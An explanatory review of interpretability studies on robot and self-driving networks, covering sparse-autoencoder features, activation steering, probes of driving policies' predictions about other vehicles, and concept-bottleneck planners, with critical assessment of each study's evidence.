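Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i for the input x, and wᵢ, the unit's value vector, is a list of fixed weights. The network's last step converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply this step to a value vector to see which tokens score highest. For one unit in PaliGemma, a vision-language model, the high-scoring tokens include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

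Häon and colleagues sampled 10 value vectors from each layer of PaliGemma and of π0, a vision-language-action model built on it. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. The proportion of meaningful vectors was similar in both models, so these vectors can keep their link to words even in a network that outputs only movements.

To steer a robot, the researchers picked a group of units whose top tokens suggested a word such as "fast" and held their activations at a fixed value while the policy ran. They tried groups of 10 and 20 units in OpenVLA on ten long tasks from the simulated benchmark LIBERO. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average when they fixed the "fast" units than when they fixed the "slow" ones. The "up" units had a much larger effect in late layers (average displacement 0.086) than in early ones (0.007).

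The physical test used a UR5 arm and π0-FAST, a version of π0 with 3 billion parameters. The model had never controlled this set-up, so the researchers fine-tuned it on their own demonstrations. The arm carried a toy penguin at various heights in 75 demonstrations and a toy seal at various speeds in 120. The instructions mentioned neither height nor speed. Over 10 runs per condition, editing the "low" units produced the lowest paths and editing the "slow" units produced the slowest movements, but with the "high" or "fast" units edited, the arm's movements looked like those of the unedited policy. Editing random units made little difference, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction had a weaker effect than editing the units.

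In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the unedited policy's actions, and the researchers recorded the actions the steered versions would have taken. The test therefore doesn't show how the arm would behave if it carried out the slower actions and they changed the camera images that followed.

Häon and colleagues warn that a group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a unit's meaning can shift between models and tasks. Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the method on OpenVLA. They also changed a physical robot's behaviour, but found that the method transferred inconsistently.

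### General and memorised features

Single units are hard to interpret. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of several. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these quantities. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5, a successor to π0. In π0.5, a PaliGemma backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses the backbone's activations to produce movements.

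The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens at each time step, so a feature describes a moment in an episode rather than a place in the image. They called a feature interpretable if its activity coincided with a recognisable event or visual state. By their own judgement, 95 of 120 randomly sampled features met this standard.

An interpretable feature may still stand for a single demonstration. To separate general features from memorised ones, Swann and colleagues labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a formula to them. For LIBERO it is

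P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

The function σ turns the sum into a probability. Coverage, c, is the share of episodes in which the feature becomes active. The other three quantities are averages over those episodes: o is the number of times the feature switches on, a is its peak activation, and r is the share of the episode taken up by each active stretch. A second formula, fitted in the same way, covers DROID, a collection of demonstrations by real robots in many places.

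| Policy and recordings | Tasks | General features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 40 | 188 of 7,175 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID | 1,545 | 719 of 6,649 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 10 | 42 of 9,389 | 0.4% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on small datasets encourages memorisation. The ranking fits this, but the shares depend heavily on the formula. One feature was active in 73% of LIBERO episodes and switched on once in each. The formula gives it a probability of only 0.27, so it counts as memorised. The researchers acknowledge that they probably undercount general features. The rows differ in both policy and recordings, so either could cause the difference. For the OpenVLA row, the paper describes the recordings as matching the policy's training, but the checkpoint it names was fine-tuned on a different section of LIBERO.

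The general features mostly follow the phases of a task. In π0.5 on LIBERO, feature 1129 switches on when the gripper grasps an object and again when it places the object, so a task with two objects activates it four times. Feature 1902 is active in between and grows stronger as the arm nears the goal. Feature 128 responds when the gripper is above the object it is about to grasp. On DROID, a feature for pinching thin objects is about half as active when the gripper closes on a can or a block.

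Swann and colleagues then added two of these features to the activations in simulation, on three tasks each. With feature 128, the robot went to the right object and hovered above it without picking it up. With feature 1902, it skipped the grasp and moved straight to the goal, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. These are individual examples, without success rates or a comparison with random directions. Many other clearly interpretable features affected the robot little or unpredictably.

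### When a policy ignores its instruction

The features above follow what the arm is doing, but a VLA should also follow instructions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared five VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters, along with ACT, an 80-million-parameter model that takes no instructions. The table shows how often the VLAs succeeded with the correct instruction and with an empty one. The scene gives strong clues to the task in LIBERO-Object but is ambiguous in LIBERO-Goal.

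| Model | Object, correct | Object, empty | Goal, correct | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion) | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| π0.5 (3 billion) | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 (3 billion) | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA (1 billion) | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| SmolVLA (450 million) | 89.2% | 0% | – | – |

In the larger comparison by Grant and colleagues, most of the models can often infer the task without an instruction when the scene makes it obvious, but SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts without one. These results don't support the claim in an early version of the study, which covered three models, that vision completely dominates language.

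A policy can receive an instruction without following its meaning. When the researchers put "do not" in front of a task, π0.5 still completed it in 96.7% of 30 runs. Yet linear probes on late layers could identify the type of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy in every VLA. This is another case of information that a probe can decode but the policy may not use. The probes' accuracy also doesn't show that the network represents what the instruction asks for, because a probe can tell these types apart by their wording alone.

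### Replaying one task in the scene of another

Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them into the action expert while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. Over 1,968 episodes, the actions were closer to those of the recorded task 99.6% of the time, but the robot completed the new task in 2.6% of episodes. The researchers conclude that the policy stores a "coordinate-bound motor program", a path through fixed points in the workspace. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T (57.0%). The figure for X-VLA was 99.8%, but it excludes the 60% of steps in which the actions resembled both tasks about equally.

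The π0.5 result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers overwrote the activations for all 50 planned actions in layers 16 and 17, the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. The model does almost no computation after that point that could adjust the movement to the new scene. The arm would therefore repeat the recorded path even if earlier layers had computed that path from the object's position. Random activations of the same size did not produce the path, but they contain no recorded movement to repeat.

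A test on a physical UR10e arm has the same weakness. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, including putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. When they gave the toy instruction but inserted activations recorded during block stacking, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. With the tasks swapped, it moved the toy in 18 of 26. It never did the recorded task without inserted activations, and did it once in 48 runs with random ones. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed on whatever was there, or on empty air. Without inserted activations, it went to the new position. So the policy could find the object from the camera images, but the insertion gave it a movement meant for the old position.

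Behavioural tests are better evidence that VLAs rely on remembered positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects slightly reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero and π0.5's to at most 38%.

Another of their edits gives more evidence about what the activations represent. They gave the policies no instruction and edited the activations at the positions where the instruction would be. This restored the choice of goal in four of the five VLAs, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. In models with a separate action expert, the expert still had to compute the path from the current scene, so the edit seems to have carried information about which task to do.

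### Why averaging can destroy an action

Each of π0.5's 50 planned actions has its own token in the action expert. Suppose a plan has only three actions (reach forward, grip and pull back) and one activation represents their forward speeds as 4, 0 and −4, which average to 0. If a sparse autoencoder is trained on activations averaged across tokens, and its output replaces the activations at all three tokens, each action gets a forward speed of 0 and the arm stays where it is.

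Grant and colleagues measured this damage. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of runs with an SAE that handled each token separately, but in 3% with one trained on averages. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 80% to 7%, SmolVLA hardly changed, and X-VLA improved from 51% to 80%. An SAE trained on averages can reconstruct the average almost perfectly and still ruin the action, because averaging has already removed the differences between tokens. In OpenVLA-OFT, the damage disappeared when the researchers kept the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct. Swann and colleagues avoided the problem because they used averages only to find features, and steered by adding a direction to the original activations.

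### Features tied to events

Swann and colleagues labelled features by comparing their activity with video, which is slow and doesn't show that a feature matters. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, started from the arm's movement instead. An algorithm picked the smallest set of moments whose positions, joined by straight lines, stayed close to the gripper's real path. The researchers grouped these moments by camera image, robot state and progress through the task, and kept the groups that occurred in at least half the episodes. The groups correspond to events such as contact, grasp and release. A feature scored highly if it spiked, switched on or switched off at one of these moments.

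Each policy's top features were set to zero one at a time. The table gives the average change in success, in percentage points, compared with zeroing features chosen for high activity or at random.

| How they chose the features | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5 backbone | π0.5 action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at events | −19.2 | −0.7 to −2.7 | −81.2 to −96.4 |
| High average activity | −4.5 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
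| Random | +0.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, a feature's timing indicated its importance better than its strength did, but in π0.5 timing added little. Removing one feature from π0.5's backbone had little effect, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Removing one from its action expert made performance collapse, whichever score the researchers used to choose the feature. In OpenVLA, removing the chosen features harmed other tasks about as much as the task they were chosen for, so they weren't specific to that task.

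Jin and colleagues warn that a robot can succeed without a general understanding of its task, so its policy need not form clean concepts, and "perfectly disentangled SAE features should not be assumed". Their method detects only events that show up in the gripper's path, so it would miss a cup slipping while the arm keeps moving smoothly. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead sorts features by whether they are associated with a certain kind of failure or with success. This can help predict failures, but it doesn't show what the features represent.

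In two tasks with a bowl, Jin and colleagues amplified features in the action expert to 1.5 times their normal activation. One feature, which had scored highly in the ranking, raised the lift by 7.2 centimetres. Another, which came from a random sample, still raised it by 6.1. The robot completed the task in all 50 runs. On a real Mobile ALOHA robot, suppressing features in the action expert's last layer left the arm further from the coloured chips it had been told to approach, but the researchers could not reliably make it approach the other colour.

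### What steering proves about meaning

A feature's effect on the arm isn't enough to establish what the feature means, as the random feature that lifted the bowl shows. Suppose the arm's upward speed, in centimetres per second, is half of one activation in the last layer. Adding 2 to that activation makes the arm rise 1 centimetre per second faster, whether it holds a bowl, a cup or nothing. Someone who tried this only on bowls might label the activation "lift the bowl", although it doesn't represent the bowl or anything else in the scene.

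Effects that depend on the scene are more informative. Feature 128 made the robot hover above a different object in each task, which a fixed push on the arm is unlikely to do. But the feature might only stop the gripper from descending, while the rest of the policy moves the gripper to the object as usual. Researchers could test this by adding the feature while the arm is carrying something. If the feature only blocks the descent, the arm should continue to the goal and hover there. Feature 1902 might represent the basket or just the place where the basket stood in training, and moving the basket would show which.

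An edit that changes which object the robot picks is harder to explain as a simple push in one direction if the objects change places between runs. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues changed which object π0.5 picked on a real robot, using SAE features and an empty instruction. They also report that Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed both its grasp and its choice of object with small edits based on linear probes.

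A feature may represent something even if changing it doesn't alter the robot's behaviour. In tests by Grant and colleagues, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept and task combinations, depending on the model. They attribute this to several features representing the same concept. Even a feature that passes every test need not be part of a world model. A policy could detect that the robot is holding a cup and produce the usual next movement without predicting what will happen to the cup.

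## What does a driving network represent about the road and other vehicles?

Most objects a robot arm handles stay still until the arm moves them, but a car shares the road with vehicles that move on their own, so it helps to know where they will be a few seconds from now. A policy can often drive well without this knowledge by following the car ahead at a safe distance, but this fails when another car cuts in from the side. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, 2026) looked inside driving networks for predictions about other vehicles and tested whether those predictions improve as driving improves.

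### Where will the other cars be?

The researchers studied three networks. The first is a policy with 1.4 million parameters that learned to imitate recorded drivers (behaviour cloning). The second has 1.2 million parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third, SMART, is a published model that forecasts the paths of up to 32 vehicles at once. SMART doesn't drive a particular car, so the researchers picked one vehicle in each scene as the ego vehicle and treated the nearest one as its neighbour.

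All three used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings. The networks received the tracked motion of each vehicle and an outline of the road, so they didn't have to detect cars in images. The simulator couldn't handle scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, and leaving these out reduced the data for the two policies from more than 400,000 scenes to about 90,000.

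The probe divides the area around the ego vehicle into an 8-by-8 grid that reaches 50 metres in each direction. It uses the activations for one neighbouring vehicle to predict which of the 64 cells that vehicle will occupy in one, two, three or four seconds. A second probe does the same for the ego vehicle and so reads out its planned path. The grid is coarse, with cells 12.5 metres wide. In the example of the stopped van, a car that holds its speed travels 10 metres in the first second and a braking car travels 8, so both are in the same cell. After two seconds, they have travelled 20 and 12 metres and are in different cells.

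The score is macro F1. For each cell, F1 combines precision (how often the probe is right when it predicts this cell) with recall (how many of the vehicles that end up there it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all cells, so a cell that vehicles rarely enter counts as much as one in the lane ahead. For the behaviour-cloning policy, the score for neighbours stayed below 10%, compared with more than 50% for the ego vehicle's position. The probes on activations still beat probes on the raw input. The table gives the difference for neighbours, in percentage points.

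| Policy and training scenes | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Behaviour cloning, 10,000 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Behaviour cloning, 80,000 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

Better driving did not always come with better predictions. When the reinforcement-learning policy trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 1,000, the share of runs in which it reached its goal rose from 87.5% to 98.9%, and its rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, but its gain in predictions four seconds ahead disappeared. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this policy increasingly concentrates on the near future. A linear probe could also miss predictions that the policy stores in a nonlinear form.

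When the behaviour-cloning policy was trained on 100 scenes, its gain over the raw input had little to do with how far away a vehicle would be a second later. With 10,000 or more scenes, the gain was largest for vehicles that would be close. But among nearby vehicles, the gain was no larger for those approaching than for those moving away, although approaching vehicles matter most for safety.

### The last second before a collision

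For episodes that ended in a collision, the researchers then compared the probe's predicted probability for each cell shortly before the crash with its average over whole episodes. In the behaviour-cloning policy, the area around the ego vehicle stood out clearly only in the last second (10 steps). Two, three and four seconds before the crash, the signal was weak and spread out. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to analyse.

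Braking one second before a collision is often too late to prevent it. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but a stationary obstacle one second away is only 10 metres ahead.

But collisions are a biased sample. If a policy predicts a dangerous vehicle early and brakes in time to avoid a collision, the episode never enters the analysis. The late signal may help explain the crashes, but it doesn't show that these policies usually detect danger late. To test that, researchers would have to run the same analysis on near misses.

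### Driving on an empty road

In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes that the policies had not trained on. Both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards the goal when the ego vehicle was alone, even though driving should be easier with fewer vehicles around. In one example, the lone car crashed after about four seconds, and from then on the probe no longer decoded a plan that led to the goal. The car also crashed with the other vehicles present, but the decoded plan returned to the correct route.

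The researchers conclude that the policies partly depend on other vehicles in a spurious way. A policy could, for instance, use traffic to infer where the road goes. Another explanation is that empty roads were unfamiliar, because the recordings contain little driving without other vehicles. The problem shrank with more training data, which fits both explanations.

### Moving a neighbour inside the network

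These results don't show whether the predictions affect the ego vehicle's plan. To test this, the researchers edited the activations for one neighbour in an early layer:

g′ = g + (α/|S|) Σ wₗˢ

Here g is the list of activations for that neighbour, and wₗˢ is the probe's direction for cell l at time s. The sum runs over the |S| future times in the set S, and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit makes the network encode the neighbour as heading for cell l, and the researchers then read the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer.

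In some scenes, the edit moved the neighbour into the ego vehicle's path to test whether the plan would avoid it. In others, it replaced the network's wrong prediction of the neighbour's position with the true position.

| Network | Plan adapted to a new conflict | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
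| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

Each network's plan changed in about six out of ten cases. The behaviour-cloning policy changed its route in 20 of 23 cases that called for it, but planned to speed up in only 4 of 15. In several failures, the ego vehicle's plan stayed in the same cells when the researchers moved the car in front further ahead.

This is evidence that the networks use what they represent about their neighbours, but it is weaker than the evidence from the Sokoban agent, where random edits served as a comparison throughout. Jeon and colleagues show random edits in only a few examples. In one, the plan stayed the same, and in another it turned into a zigzag, so it is unclear how many of the plans would have changed after any edit of the same size. They also measured the effect on a plan that a probe decoded in coarse cells, not on a path that the car drove. The evidence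 that corrections help comes from only 34 cases, of which 20 succeeded.

### Speed, direction and type of road user

Earlier work had edited the activations of motion forecasters, networks that predict the paths of road users but don't drive. In *Words in Motion* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Taş and Wagner studied three of these networks, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They sorted recorded movements into classes such as low or high speed, left or right turn, and accelerating or decelerating, then trained linear probes to tell the classes apart. For RedMotion on Waymo's recordings, the probe identified the speed class with 94.5% accuracy. The forecasters receive each road user's past speed as an input, so this shows only that they keep the information in a form that a linear probe can read.

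Taş and Wagner then built control vectors, which are directions for steering a forecast. They took pairs of activations from opposite classes, such as slow and fast, subtracted one from the other, and used the main direction of the differences. Adding the speed vector to RedMotion's activations made the predicted road user faster, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. They also built a version of the vector with an SAE. At a strength of −50, this version reduced the predicted speed by about 50%, and predicted speed changed almost linearly with strength (R² = 0.98).

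In one example, increasing a vehicle's speed before a right turn also changed its predicted route to one that fitted the lanes. The later layers seem to have combined the new speed with the map rather than just stretching the old path.

The vectors for speed, acceleration and road-user type point in almost the same direction. The speed vector was 11.5° from the acceleration vector and 10.9° from the one that leads from "pedestrian" to "vehicle". The acceleration and road-user vectors were 6.8° apart. Two random directions in a layer with 128 activations would usually be close to 90° apart. Taş and Wagner regard the overlap as expected, because vehicles are faster than pedestrians and accelerating makes a road user faster. But it also means that researchers who steer a pedestrian's speed push the pedestrian's representation towards "vehicle". Nicolson and colleagues found similar entanglement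 in concept activation vectors for images.

Taş and Wagner also used the speed vector to correct forecasts. They altered the test recordings so that every road user moved at about half its real speed after the forecast began. RedMotion's best forecast for each road user was then wrong by 3.27 metres on average. Applying the vector at a strength of −50 reduced the error to 1.17 metres. Because they had created the slowdown and chosen the strength to match it, the natural comparison would be to halve the speed of the finished forecasts, but they report a comparison only with unedited forecasts.

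### A planner that starts from a camera image

A network that receives camera images has to find the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built SMTS, a small planner of this kind that uses a single front camera. They designed it so that all the information from the image passes through one list of 384 numbers, called the query, before the network plans a path.

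The query starts with the car's motion over the last four seconds and its intended route (straight, left or right). It then collects information from the image in four rounds of attention. The planner uses the final query to generate 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, predicts how far each is from what a human driver would do, and selects the best. On Waymo's public dataset of unusual driving scenes, the selected path was on average 1.40 metres from the recorded one, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three similar planners.

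The researchers trained an SAE with 384 features on the final query, with at most 24 features active at a time. They grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which gave four clusters. In the scenes that most activated each cluster, the car was, respectively, going straight slowly or standing still, going straight at high speed, turning left, and turning right. When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active cluster, that cluster matched the route intent in 98.3% of scenes.

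This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because route intent is one of the planner's inputs. The clusters show that the network keeps this input as a prominent part of its code, but not that it works out from the image where the car should go. The same applies to speed, which is also an input. Most scenes are also straight driving. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right, which gives an overall accuracy of 98.3% only if roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes are straight. Always answering "straight" would therefore be about that accurate.

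Gagvani and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the SAE features came from the image and how much came from each of the planner's other inputs. They ran each of 9,000 images through the planner six times, once for each combination of the three route intents and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving at about 6 metres per second.

| Source of variation | Share |
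|---|---|
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
| Motion history alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with intent, history or both | 18.5% |

The image alone accounts for 14.3% of the variation. A further 18.5% comes from interactions between the image and the other inputs. For example, a red light might change the features more when the car is moving than when it is standing still. So about a third of the variation involves the image. These shares depend on the inputs the researchers chose. They gave every image all three intents, even where there was nowhere to turn, which probably made intent look more important than it is on real routes.

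### Traffic lights and stop signs

Gagvani and colleagues edited the images to find out which parts of a scene the features respond to. One network detected the objects in a scene, a second proposed a suitable change, and a third altered the picture. They obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. The car's motion and route intent stayed the same.

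In one example, turning a green light red strongly changed a few features, and the planned path switched from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. The first edit shows that the planner can respond to a traffic light's colour, which it receives only through the camera. But in one failed case, the editing network put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. If the planned path changes after such an edit, the missing cars might be the cause.

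The researchers then amplified single features and measured the effect on the plan. Some had strong and consistent effects. The best feature for braking increased it by 0.7 standard deviations, and the average response always grew with more amplification. Oddly, this feature belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, so a cluster's label is a poor guide to how its features affect the plan.

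If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become more active when a red light, stop sign or pedestrian appears, and amplifying it should make the car brake. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between them was 0.17, which explains only 3% of the variation. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive, but acknowledge that some features that respond to the edits do not reliably cause braking.

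A feature's activity during braking in ordinary scenes doesn't reliably predict the effect of amplifying it either. Amplification changed braking in the direction this association suggested for 57% of features. For path curvature, the figure was only 40%.

### Choosing a better path

Gagvani and colleagues also used the SAE features to improve the planner's choice of path. The planner often generates a good path but selects a worse one. On average, the selected path ranked 16.7th out of 50 by closeness to the path the human driver took. The researchers trained a small additional network, the adapter, to predict the errors in the planner's scores from the SAE features. Correcting the scores with these predictions improved the average rank to 15.6 and reduced the distance from the human driver's path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres.

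Most of this improvement came from the adapter, not the SAE. An adapter that received the original query instead of the SAE features reduced the distance by 2.74%. Another, with an encoder of the same size trained from scratch, reduced it by 2.86%. The SAE features therefore added a little more than half a percentage point. All the tests compare planned paths with recorded ones, so they don't show how the car would behave if it followed the new path and the scene changed.

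### Using features to find faults

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) looked for features that make a planner drive badly. They trained SAEs on two published research planners, iPad and GTRS. Both planners score many candidate paths and pick the best. GTRS scores each aspect of driving separately, such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, which let the researchers trace which features affect which score.

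Many features responded to a car ahead of the ego vehicle. They differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour, and two responded to it at different moments. Another feature was active for yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene, this feature was highly active and lowered the score for going straight, but the planner still selected a straight path. The planner seems to have represented the possibility of turning left even though it did not select it.

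The researchers also found that iPad's features did not change at all when they removed the image from its rear camera, so the planner represented nothing that only this camera could show. A car approaching quickly from behind matters during a lane change, but apparently iPad's training did not require it to use the rear view. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other planners trained on data from NAVSIM, the benchmark on which Latent-WAM was tested, have the same gap.

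In GTRS, a feature for a car close ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Cars often queue at red lights, so the association is useful in most scenes, but it could mislead the planner when there is no car between it and a red light. Image edits like those of Gagvani and colleagues could test this by changing the colour of the light while keeping the car ahead in place.

To repair GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero. One of them had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The table shows the effect on the NAVSIM benchmark, where higher is better.

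| Measure | With the SAE, unedited | With three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The repaired version also did better than the original planner, which had no SAE and scored 0.524. It drove more safely but made less progress, and engineers can also make a planner more cautious just by giving progress less weight.

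We can't be sure the researchers removed a specific fault. They chose the features for their influence on the scores, not for what the features represent, so we don't know what the planner stopped representing. The composite score also rose, to 0.552, when they inserted a larger SAE with 1,024 features and removed nothing, so small inaccuracies in the rebuilt activations can improve this planner's score by themselves. Removing other groups of three features would show how much of the improvement depended on which three they chose.

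### Cars on public roads

Researchers built the networks in these studies themselves or used published research models. Cars that carry passengers run on other networks. Probing those requires their weights or recordings of their activations, and people outside the companies have neither. Outsiders know about these networks' internal representations only from the companies' descriptions.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model pass learned embeddings (lists of activations) to one another, and the company can train the parts together as one network. The model also produces structured representations, such as objects, their attributes and the elements of the road network. In Semafor, Jones's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025) describes the publication as an attempt to build trust after several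 deadly incidents involving pets.

In a later post, Waymo (2026) explains that a fast system processes the combined sensor data and controls the car in real time, while a slower vision-language model provides "hints" about unusual situations. The company found that vision-language models are too slow to control the car directly and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cites a study with a similar result. That study used linear probes to test two projectors, the components that pass image features to the language model, and found that neither preserved fine-grained spatial information.

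*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a slide deck by Waymo's head of machine-learning platforms, describes more fully what passes between the parts. The encoder turns camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings. The vision-language model adds its own embeddings, and descriptions and reasons in text. A third part, the world decoder, outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users.

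Engineers at Waymo can compare the listed objects and predictions with what happened, which is harder with a purely end-to-end network. But the embeddings may contain information that isn't in the lists, such as an association between a car ahead and a red light. Engineers would need the methods in this section to find it.

Tesla's cars also run on an end-to-end network, and Gagvani and colleagues mention that Wayve is deploying such models on public streets. These facts don't show what the networks represent, and Wayve's GAIA simulators run outside the car. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people greatly exaggerate the difference between Waymo's and Tesla's designs. It cites EMMA, a Waymo research model that turns camera data directly into planned paths, objects and road elements. EMMA was a prototype that reasoned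 poorly about space and needed a lot of computation, so probing it might not show what Waymo's cars represent.

Safety statistics measure how a car drives and don't show what its network represents. Tsui reports that by the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles with no human driver. According to the company's own figures, they had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver would have over the same distance, in three categories ranging from crashes that trigger an airbag to those with serious injuries. The reinforcement-learning policy that Jeon and colleagues studied drove better as it trained on more scenes, but its longer-range predictions about other vehicles became harder to read.

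## Can a self-driving car report its reasons in human concepts?

Engineers who look for a reason inside a finished driving network have to find a signal for it and then check whether the network uses that signal. They can avoid this search by building the network with a concept bottleneck, a layer of concepts that people have named in advance and that every decision must pass through. In the example of the stopped van, this layer would score concepts such as "stopped vehicle ahead" and "pedestrian nearby", and the part of the network that chooses between braking and driving on would receive only those scores. Other developers train a driving network to write out its reasons in sentences.

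### How CW-Net works

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, added a concept bottleneck to an existing planner and ran it in a real car (*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, 2026). They call their method the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net).

The planner had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. It doesn't process camera images, because a separate perception module gives it a list of the objects around the car. It then chooses a path in four steps:

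1. A generator proposes 146 candidate paths.
2. A scene encoder turns the list of objects into a latent code, h.
3. A second encoder, E, combines h with each path, τ, into a new code.
4. A reward layer, R, gives each of these codes a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

CW-Net replaces R with a concept classifier, C, and a new reward layer, R′. The score for a path becomes

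r′ = R′(C(E(h, τ)))

R′ receives only the concept scores from C, so nothing else about the scene or the path can affect the choice. A display in the car shows the scores as percentages.

Suppose there are only two concepts, "approaching stopped vehicle" (ASV) and "slow", and R′ computes slow × (2 × ASV − 1). Near the van, ASV is 0.9 for both candidate paths, while "slow" is 0.8 for braking and 0.1 for driving on. Braking gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and driving on gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the car brakes. If ASV fell to 0.1, the rewards would be −0.64 and −0.08, and the car would drive on. The real R′ is a small neural network, but it also has to compute rewards from the concept scores.

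Kenny and colleagues left the rest of the planner unchanged and trained only C and R′, using the average of two errors:

L = ½(L_concept + L_trajectory)

The first error is large when the concept scores differ from human-readable labels for the scene, and the second is large when CW-Net selects a different path from the original planner.

One of the two training sets had 500,000 scenarios and eight concepts, including "at an intersection" and "within 3 metres of another vehicle". The other had 3 million scenarios and ten concepts, including "close to a cyclist". Pairing each scenario with 146 paths gives 73 million training examples for the first set and 438 million for the second. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* puts the number of scenes at 130 million, which matches neither set.

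In simulation, adding the concept layer changed every driving measure by less than 1%. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes this as a comparison with top driving algorithms, but the CW-Net paper compares CW-Net with the same planner without the concept layer. That planner had clear weaknesses, avoiding collisions in only 81% of simulations that began from a standstill.

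### Three surprises on the test track

Kenny and colleagues then drove the car on a private track with a safety driver, who watched the display and explained what the car seemed to be doing. Three situations surprised the driver.

In the first, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off again. This fits the display's explanation, but it isn't evidence for the concept bottleneck, because the test used an alternative design. In that design, the classifier is essentially a probe on an ordinary planner, running alongside the original reward layer without influencing the path.

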